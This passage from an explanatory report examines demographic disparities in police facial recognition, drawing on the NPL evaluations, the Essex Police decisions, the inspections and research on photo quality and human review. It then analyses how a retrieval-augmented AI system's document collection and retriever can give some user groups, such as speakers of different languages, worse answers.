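If 15% of searches are mated, meaning the person is in the database, about 43% of all searches return a candidate at a threshold of 0.70 (0.15 × 99.8% + 0.85 × 32.6%). At 0.90, about 14% do. Correct matches account for only about one percentage point of the 29-point drop. The rest comes from searches that returned only wrong people.

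The police may have lost many more correct matches than this example suggests. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, while a still from a security camera tends to score lower even against the right person, so a higher threshold would exclude more true matches. The two percentages don't show how many of the lost matches were correct or how the wrong ones were divided between groups, and both are needed to judge the decision to lower the threshold.

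### The Idemia test

Another way to reduce false positives is to change the algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) covers the algorithm intended for the Home Office's new Strategic Facial Matching service. The laboratory used the same volunteers' photographs and essentially the same gallery as in the Cognitec test.

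Idemia's algorithm made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981, so the laboratory considers it equitable in this range.

Below the range, the groups still differed, but much less than with Cognitec's algorithm. At a threshold that gave an overall FPIR of 2.0%, the rate was 1.5% for White people, 2.4% for both Asian and Black people, and 3.8% for Black women. At the nearest comparable setting, with an overall rate of 2.7%, Cognitec's algorithm had rates of 0.04% for White people and 9.9% for Black women. Changing the algorithm therefore narrowed the gap considerably without changing the gallery's balance.

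When the overall false positive identification rate was 5%, Black women still had the highest rate, at 9.1%. The differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant at that setting, but the lower rate for people over 41 was. At a very high threshold, where the overall true positive identification rate fell to 95%, the rate was 90.2% for Black women and 98.3% for Asian men, and the laboratory found significant differences by both sex and ethnicity.

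Using Idemia's better algorithm instead of Cognitec's makes little difference to who appears on the candidate list if investigators use no threshold. When each group had the same number of probe images, 19% of Idemia's top wrong candidates were Black women and 12% were White men, compared with 20% and 13% for Cognitec. Idemia's error-free range helps only if the police set a threshold within it.

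That range may not hold in the much larger Police National Database. Closer lookalikes in a larger database could raise the highest scores of wrong matches, although database size hardly affected Idemia's earlier algorithms in NIST's 2019 tests. Poor-quality search photographs could also lower the scores of correct matches. The laboratory notes that police may have to adjust the threshold to the quality of their photographs.

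### The Corsight test

Live facial recognition gives the police less control over the photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The same 401 volunteers had walked past the cameras about ten times each, among an estimated 132,000 members of the public. The laboratory ran the recordings through Corsight's algorithm and analysed only the volunteers' results, because it knew who they were.

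The watchlist again held about 180,000 custody photographs in six equal groups, far more than police had used on the street. The laboratory chose this size to produce enough false alerts to study. It then divided the FPIR by 10 and by 100 to estimate the rates for watchlists of 18,000 and 1,800.

To decide whether a setting was equitable, the laboratory first checked whether the groups' results differed significantly. If they did, it checked whether the highest group FPIR exceeded one false alert per 1,000 people, the limit College of Policing guidance suggests for most deployments. The rates in the table below are for the full watchlist, and the verdicts are for the smaller watchlists.

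| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black women | Equitable with 18,000 photographs? | Equitable with 1,800? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.4% | 2.93% | 10.24% | No | No |
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 5.02% | No | Yes |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 2.67% | No | Yes |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 0.83% | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 0.33% | Yes | Yes |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0.00% | Yes | Yes |

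The size of the watchlist can thus determine whether the same algorithm meets the College's limit. At a threshold of 50, the estimated FPIR for Black women is 0.27% with 18,000 photographs, which is above the limit, and 0.027% with 1,800, which is well below it. The relative difference between the groups is the same in both cases.

The "equitable" verdict at a threshold of 55 rests on seven false alerts involving three volunteers: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The group averages imply that the woman accounted for five of the seven. The laboratory says there were too few alerts to reveal a difference between groups, so "equitable" means only that the test did not show a significant difference, and one may still exist. By the same calculation, 16 of the 21 false alerts at a threshold of 50 involved Black women, who made up 15% of the volunteers.

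The estimates for smaller watchlists also assume that the six groups remain equal in size. If half of an 18,000-photograph watchlist showed Black men, up from a sixth, and all false matches for Black men were with other Black men, their estimated FPIR would triple. At a threshold of 50, it would rise from 0.06% to about 0.18%, which is over the limit. At 55, it would rise from 0.02% to 0.06%, which is still under the limit. With a higher threshold, a watchlist can therefore be more uneven before the FPIR exceeds the limit, but the police would have to know how uneven theirs was.

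The system's success in finding people on the watchlist also varied. At 55, TPIR was 94% for Black men and 86% for White men, although the differences among the six groups were not statistically significant. TPIR varied slightly more by day and location, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. More Black volunteers attended on the Piccadilly Circus day than on the others, which may partly explain Black volunteers' higher rate.

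### The Cambridge study and Essex Police

Essex Police, which uses Corsight's algorithm, had commissioned two studies of it with the Home Office and the police chiefs' council. One was the laboratory's test, and the other was a field test that University of Cambridge researchers ran with 188 participants. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* describes both studies and the force's response to them.

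Both studies found that the algorithm recognised Black men better than any other group, though the difference was statistically significant only in the Cambridge study. If a Black man and a White man who are both on the watchlist walk past the camera, the Black man is therefore more likely to be stopped, even if the system makes no false alerts.

The force received the Cambridge results three months before the laboratory's. It suspended live facial recognition while it investigated them and waited for the laboratory's study. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, confirms in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that the force had identified possible risks of inaccuracy and bias.

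Essex Police then asked Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, to help interpret the two studies. Taylor advised against a threshold below 50 unless there was an exceptional need to find as many people as possible. Taylor saw no support for going above 55, because the system would miss more offenders who threatened the public. Lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would identify 1.7% more people but raise the proportion of false alarms by 0.23%. Taylor thought this trade-off was not necessarily worthwhile. The force decided that it could operate fairly at 55.

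Essex Police summarises the studies more favourably than the laboratory's results support. It says neither study found evidence that the algorithm disproportionately or excessively misidentifies people. This is consistent with the laboratory's results at thresholds of 55 and above, but at 50 and below the laboratory found statistically significant differences in false alerts, with the highest rate among Black women.

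The force also describes the false positive rate as substantially below the national limit of one in 1,000. With 18,000 photographs and a threshold of 55, the laboratory's overall estimate is about one in 5,700, but its figures imply a rate of about one in 1,200 for Black women. That second estimate is based on one volunteer's false alerts, so the true rate could be well below the limit or above it.

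The force also does not normally record the demographic make-up of its watchlists. It says it selects people using crime data and intelligence, not personal characteristics. But a list chosen without regard to ethnicity can still contain many more people from one group than another, and this affects who is falsely matched. Without a record, the force cannot tell how much its watchlists differ from the laboratory's evenly split one.

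The force also examined its previous deployments and found no sign of a disparity between groups after an alert, an intervention or an arrest. That check can show whether officers treat people differently once the system has flagged them, but not which wanted people the cameras missed. The supplier has since told the force that it has changed the software to reduce the disparity, so the changed version would need its own test.

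### Reactions and the 2026 inspection

The findings on the police database took longer to reach some of the bodies that oversee policing. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had learned of the bias only the previous week. Ministers had known for more than a year. Keaney said it was disappointing that the office had not learned of the bias sooner, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

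Police and crime commissioners, who oversee local forces, were more critical. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues described the bias as built into the tool and argued that police had deployed it without adequate safeguards.

The Home Office says it wants to remove bias from the algorithms entirely, but that existing procedures protect the public in the meantime. Trained operators review the candidates before an investigator receives a match. According to the *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, police reissued their training and guidance to remind operators of these checks. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the technology and whether the bias had affected anyone.

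The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, reports that police made 291,341 searches of stored photographs in the year to March 2026. POST gives 252,798 for 2024. In the later period, 74% of searches returned at least one possible match. Either most of the people police searched for were in the gallery, or many searches returned only the wrong people, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which.

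The inspectors' findings weaken the Home Office's case that human checks are enough. CaraComp reports that some officers relied on possible matches without enough further checks. Forces also did not always record their use of the technology, so a person could become a suspect without a record of why. Gaps in the records prevent reviewers from tracing every false match, so it is hard to establish whom the bias has affected.

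Inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. Keeping these photographs in the gallery exposes the people in them to a risk of false matches that deletion would have removed. If a tenth of a gallery were overdue for deletion, deleting those photographs would cut the expected number of false matches above a fixed threshold by about a tenth, assuming they produced false matches at the same rate as the rest. Groups with a larger share of the overdue photographs would benefit more.

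According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, the ICO has audited police forces and wants them to obtain the photographs for face recognition searches from appropriate sources, limit how long they keep them, and clearly record what personal information they use and where it came from.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The change of algorithm appears to have been slower. A year after the laboratory published its results for Idemia, the inspectors still described the police algorithm as more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that forces were still using Cognitec's software during the inspection.

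## Do photo quality and human review make the errors larger or smaller?

A poor photo of the person being searched for lowers the score of a true match but hardly changes the scores of strangers. A system with a threshold then misses more people, while a system that always returns its best candidates more often ranks a wrong person first. Human reviewers can reject some of the wrong candidates, but the software selected those candidates because they look like the person in the photo, and larger galleries tend to contain closer lookalikes.

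### Where the stored photograph comes from

A booking photograph usually shows the face from the front, with even lighting and a neutral expression. Galleries can also include driving licence photographs, and any stored photograph may be years old. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* describes the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff in Detroit. Police used an outdated licence photograph in each lineup. In Woodruff's case, the search had returned an old booking photograph, and police then chose an old licence photograph although a newer one existed. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim did not mention a pregnancy when describing the culprit.

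Good algorithms can match a face to an old photograph. Grother added a personal portrait from 2004 to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with 15 algorithms from about 2023. Searches using photographs taken between 2002 and 2019 returned the portrait in first place with a high score, including one with sunglasses and one with the head turned 60 degrees. The example covers one person and reports only successful searches, so it gives no error rate.

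Lighting is one reason photo quality can differ between groups. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) compared Black and White women's scores on pairs of photographs of the same woman. Some of the White women's photographs appeared overexposed. Selecting pairs with similar or better lighting raised both groups' scores and narrowed the gap between them by about 30% to 58%. The photographer's lighting, rather than the algorithm, may therefore cause part of the gap.

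An operator can sometimes recover lost accuracy by changing only the gallery. In *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024), dark sunglasses in the probe photo made searches less accurate. Adding artificial sunglasses to every gallery photo recovered about 38% of the loss without retraining the model.

### Blur and low resolution

*Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* reports tests with degraded probe photographs and sharp gallery photographs. The researchers used MORPH, the collection in which Drozdowski and colleagues tested the watchlist imbalance effect. They used each person's latest photograph as the probe and put the older ones in the gallery. They blurred the probes in five steps or shrank them from 224×224 pixels to as little as 28×28, and tested three open-source face recognition systems.

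They measured how far apart the scores of true matches and strangers were with a statistic called d′:

d′ = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the true-match scores, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those of the highest-scoring strangers. A larger d′ means that strangers are less often confused with true matches. With sharp probes and equal numbers of people and photographs from each group, d′ for ArcFace was 9.6 for Black men, 8.4 for White men and 6.8 for both Black and White women. Women therefore had less separation between the two sets of scores even before the photographs got worse.

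Degrading the probe photos lowered the true-match scores but barely changed the scores between strangers. With ArcFace, the strongest blur put the wrong person first in just over 1% of searches for women. At 28×28 pixels, that rate exceeded 10%. The difference between women and men was much larger than the difference between Black and White people. The paper calls these false positive identification rates, but everyone in the probe photos was also in the gallery, so the rates measure how often the right person failed to come first. They don't cover searches for people who are absent from the gallery.

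These systems are several years old, but probes this small are still common. Luevano (2026) describes a typical surveillance search as comparing a good stored photograph with a face that may be only 16 to 32 pixels across.

Poor photo quality can narrow one gap between groups while widening another. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) degraded synthetic faces to imitate police images. False positives tended to be most common for Black women and were often rarest for White men, but these differences shrank as the images got worse. Missed matches were generally more common for Asian and Black women, and those differences grew. An evaluator who counted only false positives would conclude that the groups were converging, and would overlook that the system was becoming more likely to miss Asian and Black women relative to other groups.

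Pangelinan, King and Bowyer found that accuracy fell and demographic disparities grew when the gallery photograph was poor as well as the probe (*When Probe and Gallery are Low Quality*, *5th Workshop on Image/Video/Audio Quality Assessment in Computer Vision*, 2026). Summarising that result and two earlier ones, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues report that systems that are almost perfect with good photographs can have false positive identification rates "upwards of 20%" when the probe, the gallery or both are poor (*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, 2026). That figure covers all three situations, so it does not isolate the effect of poor gallery photographs.

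### More people or more photographs of each person

A group can make up a large part of a gallery because it includes many people or because each person has many photographs. *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues, 2022) found that having more people and having more photographs of each person have opposite effects on searches for people in the gallery.

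The researchers trained several networks on equal numbers of women and men from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They then built galleries from photographs of other people in CelebA. In one experiment, they changed the number of women and men but kept the average number of photographs per person the same. In the other, they kept 406 women and 406 men and changed how many photographs each had. The table shows the share of one larger network's searches in which the closest photograph showed the right person.

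| Group's share of the gallery | Women, by share of people | Men, by share of people | Women, by share of photographs | Men, by share of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 97.1% | 79.8% | 88.8% |
| 50% | 92.8% | 96.3% | 88.9% | 94.0% |
| 80% | 92.1% | 96.1% | 91.2% | 95.4% |

A gallery with more women has more possible lookalikes, but more photographs of each woman give the network more chances to find one that closely resembles the probe. The number of photographs made several times as much difference here as the number of people.

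Pangelinan and colleagues found the same pattern with AdaFace, a newer system designed for poor images. They shrank probe photos of Black men to 18×18 pixels and adjusted the threshold for each gallery. When the gallery grew from 2,500 to 12,500 men, the share of enrolled men whose top score passed the threshold fell from 94% to 90%. When the gallery held four photos of each man instead of one, the share rose from 87% to 92%.

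Counting only people can therefore miss important differences in the number of photographs per person. In the version of MORPH that the blur study used, Black men averaged 6.4 photographs each, while the other groups averaged about four. When the researchers gave every group the same number of people and photographs, the difference in d′ between Black and White men fell from 1.5 to 1.1.

Each extra photograph of a person in the gallery adds another chance that a search for someone else will falsely match them. The risk probably grows more slowly than the number of photographs, because photographs of the same person resemble one another. Someone police have photographed five times is easier to find when guilty, but also somewhat more likely to be falsely matched when innocent.

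Cherepanova and colleagues also show that a gallery's makeup can hide a model's weakness. They trained the network in the table on 90% men and 10% women. In a balanced gallery, it was right for 93.1% of searches for men and 81.4% of searches for women. In a smaller gallery that was also 90% men, the figures were 93.6% and 90.6%. The gap shrank from 11.7 points to 3.0 because the second gallery contained few women to confuse with one another. Developers often split one collection at random into training and test data, which gives both the same imbalance and can make a biased model look nearly fair.

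### Checks by trained examiners

Police forces often answer concerns about false matches by saying that a person checks every match. American police guidelines quoted in *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) call this review "arguably the most important" step. The British inspectorate found that some officers skipped further checks, but the task is difficult even for a careful examiner.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* reviews three studies of examiners. In one, which used older software, professionals compared a probe with the eight most similar passport photographs from a gallery of more than a million, and detected the match about 70% of the time. Another found that newer software made the task harder, because the wrong candidates on its lists are more convincing. Examiners picked the right person less often when that person was on the list, and correctly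 rejected fewer lists when the person was absent. A third study gave examiners 10, 50 or 100 candidates, and longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct matches. In Robert Williams's case, the examiner had a list of 243 candidates and chose the ninth.

Human review can still stop many false matches, but its benefit is easy to overestimate. If software returned a wrong person in 5% of searches and examiners accepted one wrong candidate in ten, multiplying the rates would suggest that 0.5% of searches end in a false match. That is correct only if the one-in-ten rate was measured on the kind of candidates the software returns. An examiner who does well on random pairs of strangers may do much worse on the closest lookalike from a gallery of millions.

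### The lineup experiment

After a search, American police may put the candidate's photograph in a lineup with five fillers, people known to be innocent. The witness then becomes a second human check. In July 2026, researchers at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology reported an experiment on whether gallery size affects this check.

The participants were 104 Notre Dame students. Before each lineup, they studied a photograph of the "suspect" and had to correctly sort eight more photographs into those of the same man and those of other men before they could continue. After a short break, they looked at six lineup photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the suspect. Some lineups included him, and in the others the researchers replaced him with the man ArcFace found most similar to him in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs. The other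 five photographs in each suspect's lineup stayed the same. All the photographs were of Black men.

| Lineup | Picked the suspect or his lookalike | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect present | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Lookalike from 500 photographs | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 photographs | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Lookalike from about 24,000 photographs | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

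Participants picked the lookalike about 1.3 times as often as the average filler with the two smaller galleries, and 2.4 times as often with the largest. The fillers no longer protected him well, because he resembled the suspect much more closely than they did.

An identification is also weaker evidence when the candidate comes from a large gallery. Participants picked the true suspect 6.7 times as often as a lookalike from the smallest gallery, but only 2.7 times as often as one from the largest. Suppose an investigator thinks the candidate has a 20% chance of being guilty. By these figures, an identification would raise that chance to 63% after a search of the smallest gallery and to 40% after a search of the largest.

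The researchers also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average confidence in a wrong choice was 5.8 out of 10 with the smallest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest. Only the difference between the middle and largest galleries was statistically significant, and the averages include people who picked fillers.

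The experiment used eight suspect identities, and only six of them appeared in the lineups for the largest gallery. The 20.2% comes from 21 sets of six lookalikes, so a few unusually strong resemblances could have strongly influenced it. The largest gallery also came from a later version of MORPH. Average similarity between suspect and lookalike rose by only 0.07 when the gallery grew tenfold from 500 to 5,000, then by 0.16 when it grew less than fivefold. The change of version may have contributed to the larger increase.

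The students were also playing witnesses. Trained examiners might have rejected some of the lookalikes before they reached a lineup, although the researchers expect larger galleries to cause the same problem even with an examiner involved. The photographs showed only Black men, so the experiment is evidence that gallery size matters but cannot show a difference between groups.

An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 addresses part of the problem. If police use face recognition to identify a suspect, they may not hold a lineup unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. A witness's choice in the lineup is therefore not the only evidence supporting a match that software selected by appearance.

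### Estimating whether the person is in the gallery

Examiners' task would be easier if the system could warn them that the person they want is probably not in the gallery. To predict this, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, use the other stored photographs of the top candidate. Those photographs should also rank near the top if the candidate is the right person, but much lower if the candidate is a stranger who happened to have a similar beard or expression in one photograph.

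The researchers searched for each person twice, with and without that person's photographs in the gallery. They then trained a small neural network to predict whether the person was in the gallery, using the ranks of three further photographs of the top candidate. With AdaFace and good probes, the network was right about 98% of the time for all four groups. With 28×28-pixel probes, it was right for 93% of Black men, 94% of White men, 90% of Black women and 89% of White women. The researchers describe the accuracy as similar across groups, but at low resolution the error rate for women was about 1.7 times the rate for men.

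The researchers trained a separate classifier for each group and level of quality, so an operator would need to know both. The method also needs at least two photographs of the candidate. The National Physical Laboratory's gallery had about 180,000 photographs of 116,000 people, so at least 52,000 people had only one photograph, and the method could not give a warning for them.

A second method works even with one photograph per person. Ten networks search the same gallery, and the system treats the person as present only if all ten rank the same candidate first. Pangelinan and colleagues introduced it at the *CVPR 2026 Biometrics Workshop* and reported smaller differences between groups than with two fixed-threshold methods. Their later study tested it more widely, but only on Black men. The table gives results for a gallery of 12,926 men with two photographs each. Each pair of figures gives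 the share of men in the gallery whom the method correctly classed as present, then the share of absent men whom it correctly classed as absent.

| Probe | All ten networks agree | Threshold adjusted to the probe quality | Threshold set on good photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% / 93.9% | 99.8% / 99.8% | 99.8% / 99.8% |
| 18×18 pixels | 84.2% / 96.7% | 89.5% / 89.2% | 33.0% / 100% |
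| 14×14 pixels | 33.0% / 98.4% | 64.4% / 65.1% | 0.9% / 100% |

A threshold works better than agreement when the probe photo is good. With very poor probe photos, the fixed threshold misses almost everyone, while the adjusted threshold wrongly accepts about a third of the absent men. Agreement misses two thirds of the men who are present but seldom accepts an absent man.

When the person was in the gallery and all ten networks agreed, they had the right man in 97% to 100% of cases. That figure leaves out searches for people who are not in the gallery, so it overstates how often an agreed candidate is correct. If only 15% of searches were for people in the gallery, about a quarter of the agreed candidates would be wrong with good probes and about a fifth with 14×14-pixel probes. Under the adjusted threshold, about 1% of candidates would be wrong with good probes, but at least three quarters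 would be wrong with the smallest ones.

The ten networks share a design and training data and differ only in their starting values, so they may make some of the same mistakes. As the gallery grew from 2,500 to 12,500 men, false agreement became slightly rarer, because there were more strangers that different networks could rank first. Pangelinan and colleagues warn that this trend could reverse in a much larger gallery, where all ten networks might rank the same very close lookalike first.

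## How can a document collection make an AI system fail some of its users?

A RAG system can fail a group of users because the corpus lacks the answers they need, the retriever ranks other documents above the right ones, or the documents give the rules for another place or population. All users share the same language model, so testing the model alone would not reveal these failures. Researchers have measured them mainly with documents in several languages and medical guidelines from different countries.

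### Where the answer can get lost

Suppose a tenant who lives on a houseboat asks a housing charity's chatbot how much notice her landlord must give before evicting her. If the charity has collected documents only about houses and flats, the answer is not in the collection. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a semantic search always returns its closest passages, even when none of them contains the answer. Here, those passages may mention landlords, notice and eviction but not the notice period for houseboats.

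The corpus may also contain the answer only in a language the user does not write in. Or it may contain one passage about houseboats and hundreds of similarly worded passages about flats. The language model usually receives only a handful of top-ranked passages, which may not include the right one.

Finally, the top passage may be accurate and in her language but describe the law in England when she lives in Scotland. A test of the retriever could count this as a success, because the passage answers the question as she worded it.

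Some groups also have far less written material to collect. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites about 5.8 million articles in the English Wikipedia and 64,000 in the Bengali one. English has about 1.1 billion speakers and Bengali 337 million, so English has about 27 times as many articles per speaker. The dialect of a question and bias in the documents can cause further failures, but the failures described here can occur even when the question is worded neutrally and the documents are accurate.

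### Multiplying the stages

For the system to answer from its documents, the corpus must contain the answer, the retriever must find it, and the language model must use it correctly. A group's accuracy is therefore roughly:

accuracy ≈ coverage × retrieval success × accuracy given the right passage

Coverage is the share of the group's questions whose answer is in the corpus. Retrieval success is the share of covered questions for which the retriever supplies a passage with the answer. The last factor is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers correctly. Because each factor counts only questions that passed the previous stage, the factors can be multiplied even if the stages are not independent.

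In this invented example, nine users in ten belong to a majority that the corpus serves well:

| Users | Coverage | Retrieval success | Accuracy given the right passage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (90%) | 95% | 90% | 92% | 79% |
| Minority (10%) | 60% | 75% | 92% | 41% |
| Everyone | | | | 75% |

The language model is equally good for both groups, but the minority gets right answers about half as often as the majority. Overall accuracy is 75%, only four points below the majority's, so it gives little sign of the problem.

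A better language model would not close the accuracy gap between the two groups. If the model always answered correctly when given the right passage, accuracy would rise to 86% for the majority and 45% for the minority, and the gap would grow from 37 percentage points to about 41. Raising the minority's coverage to 95% would raise its accuracy to 66%, while raising only its retrieval success to 90% would raise its accuracy to 50%.

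The formula breaks down when the model can answer without the documents. Let P be coverage multiplied by retrieval success, a the accuracy given the right passage, and g the accuracy without it. Then:

accuracy = P × a + (1 − P) × g

If g were 10% for everyone in the example, the majority's accuracy would be 80% and the minority's 47%. But g is probably lower for a group that people have written little about, because language models learn from much the same text found in these collections.

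Documents can also stop a model from using what it learned in training. In tests for *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups, three language models did worse with five retrieved abstracts than with none. When the search missed the relevant abstract, models often treated the information as unavailable and declined questions they could sometimes answer from memory. One of the three instead usually stopped without giving a final answer.

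### Arabic and English documents in one corpus

In *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025) measured each stage separately in a system with Arabic and English documents. They describe their data as corporate, but it comes from two public United Arab Emirates government websites. One publishes 390 laws, and the other gives travel information such as visa requirements and embassy contacts.

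Both sites publish every document in Arabic and English. The researchers kept only one version of each, chosen at random, so about half of each corpus was in each language and no answer appeared in both. They used software to generate about 1,600 questions on the laws and 2,000 on travel, also choosing the language at random, so each question had an even chance of being in the same language as the document that answered it.

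The retriever fetched 20 passages, a re-ranking model chose the best five, and the language model Qwen-2.5-14B wrote the answer. The researchers tried two widely used embedding models, BGE-M3 and Multilingual-E5-Large (M-E5). Another language model graded the answers, and in a separate check its grades matched native speakers' grades at least 95% of the time in both languages.

Every question came from a document in the corpus, so coverage was 100%. The table gives the success rate at each later stage among questions that passed the previous one. The product column is calculated from these rates.

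| Corpus | Embedding model | Retrieval | Re-ranking | Answer | Product | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | BGE-M3 | 82% | 89% | 79% | 58% | 60% |
| Laws | M-E5 | 67% | 87% | 79% | 46% | 50% |
| Travel | BGE-M3 | 89% | 97% | 88% | 76% | 80% |
| Travel | M-E5 | 76% | 97% | 85% | 63% | 68% |

The product comes within five points of the measured accuracy in every row. For the laws, the system answered about 10% of questions correctly when the retriever missed the answer, which accounts for most of the difference. With no documents, the language model got 27% of the legal questions right. This suggests that irrelevant passages made it do worse, although the questions the retriever missed may also have been harder.

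The averages hide large differences between combinations of languages. In each cell below, the first figure is retrieval success and the second is the accuracy of the final answer.

| Question | Document | Laws, BGE-M3 | Laws, M-E5 | Travel, BGE-M3 | Travel, M-E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92% / 67% | 88% / 67% | 93% / 85% | 90% / 86% |
| Arabic | English | 89% / 68% | 51% / 38% | 91% / 78% | 55% / 38% |
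| English | Arabic | 56% / 30% | 41% / 22% | 79% / 72% | 64% / 62% |
| English | English | 86% / 68% | 88% / 70% | 93% / 84% | 95% / 86% |

With the embedding model BGE-M3, people who asked in English about a law available only in Arabic got a correct answer 30% of the time, less than half the rate for the other combinations of question and document language. With another model, M-E5, accuracy was low whenever the two languages differed. The choice of model can also change which group is worse off. Averaged over both document languages, accuracy on travel questions was about 82% for Arabic speakers and 78% for English speakers with BGE-M3, but about 62% and 74% with M-E5.

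There are two possible explanations. The embedding models might be poor at matching an English question to an Arabic passage, or they might match them well enough but score English passages without the answer even higher. To find out which, Amiraz and colleagues searched only the documents in the language that held the answer. Retrieval success was then nearly the same for all four combinations of question and document language. The models could match questions to passages across languages but did not rank Arabic and English passages fairly against each other.

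As in a face gallery, the result of a search depends on what else is in the collection. But an operator cannot use the single-language search, because nobody knows in advance which language the answer is in.

The researchers proposed taking the ten best passages in each language instead of the 20 best overall. This raised overall retrieval success by about 3 to 5 percentage points with BGE-M3 and about 20 with M-E5. There was no significant loss when the question and document were in the same language. If the later stages worked as well as before, a 20-point gain in retrieval on the laws would give about 14 more correct answers per hundred questions.

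This remedy suits two languages with equal shares of the corpus. With ten languages, each would get only two of the 20 places. In a corpus with very few Arabic documents, half the places might go to irrelevant Arabic passages. Amiraz and colleagues leave both problems open.

### Facts recorded in only one language

After a retriever finds the right passage in another language, the language model must still use it. Ki and colleagues tested this step with facts that appeared in the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali edition of Wikipedia but not in the corresponding English article. They gave eight language models both articles and asked the same question in English and in the other language. They tested each model only on questions that it could not answer without the articles and that concerned facts more recent than its training data.

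Five large models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did about equally well in both languages. Three small open models did worse when the question was in English. The gap was 12 points for Qwen-3, 16 for Llama-3.1 and 18 for Aya-Expanse, even though Aya-Expanse's developers had trained it specifically for many languages. In the invented example, accuracy given the right passage was 92% for both groups. With a small model, that accuracy could differ between the groups too.

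These facts were all missing from the English articles, so the test does not show what Bengali speakers lose when a fact appears only in an English article. In the main tests, the model also received both articles, although the researchers report similar results when they added a search step.

Size helped much less when the articles disagreed. The researchers inserted a false version of each fact into the English article. For example, a Japanese article said an interview aired on TV Tokyo, and the altered English one said Nippon TV. All eight models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the original answer 56 percentage points more often when the question was in the unaltered article's language than when it was in English.

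The pattern reversed when the researchers put the true fact in the English article and the false one in the other. GPT-5.5 then gave the true answer to 77% of the English questions but only 20% of the others. Two people can therefore get different answers to the same question even when the system consults the same two documents, with no sign that the documents disagree.

Further training cut the gap for Llama-3.1 from 63 points to 1.5. But the training examples specified which version was right, and an operator whose documents disagree may not know which version is right.

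### Choosing the corpus by culture

An operator could instead decide where to search before fetching anything. Lee, Song and Kang (2026) tested this in *CORAL* with one set of questions about everyday life in 16 countries and another about Korean culture, which came partly from official exams. Their corpus was Wikipedia in 13 languages. The everyday questions were in English even when they concerned places such as West Java in Indonesia, where many people speak Sundanese.

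In CORAL, one language model chooses which languages to search. It then scores the retrieved documents, discards poor ones and checks whether the rest are enough. If they aren't, it chooses languages again and rewrites the search. A much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, writes the final answer. The table compares CORAL's accuracy with that of simpler approaches and groups the everyday questions by how much digital text exists in the culture's language.

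| Where the system searched | Little text | Medium | Plenty of text | Korean culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 55.7% | 63.1% | 69.3% | 48.1% |
| The culture's own language | 51.9% | 60.8% | 67.4% | 53.5% |
| Own language and English | 56.1% | 65.9% | 71.2% | 54.2% |
| All 13 languages | 56.6% | 65.9% | 69.8% | 50.8% |
| All 13, results translated into English | 57.8% | 66.8% | 69.8% | 53.8% |
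| Languages chosen by CORAL | 61.8% | 70.4% | 72.8% | 58.9% |

The model's own knowledge was weakest for the cultures with the least text. Searching all 13 languages raised accuracy for those cultures by less than a point.

Searching only a culture's own language also made answers to the everyday questions less accurate than using no documents. Gaps in small Wikipedias may explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it, because accuracy fell even for languages with plenty of text. The questions were in English, and a small model may also struggle to read documents in other languages. The same approach helped with the Korean questions, which were written in Korean.

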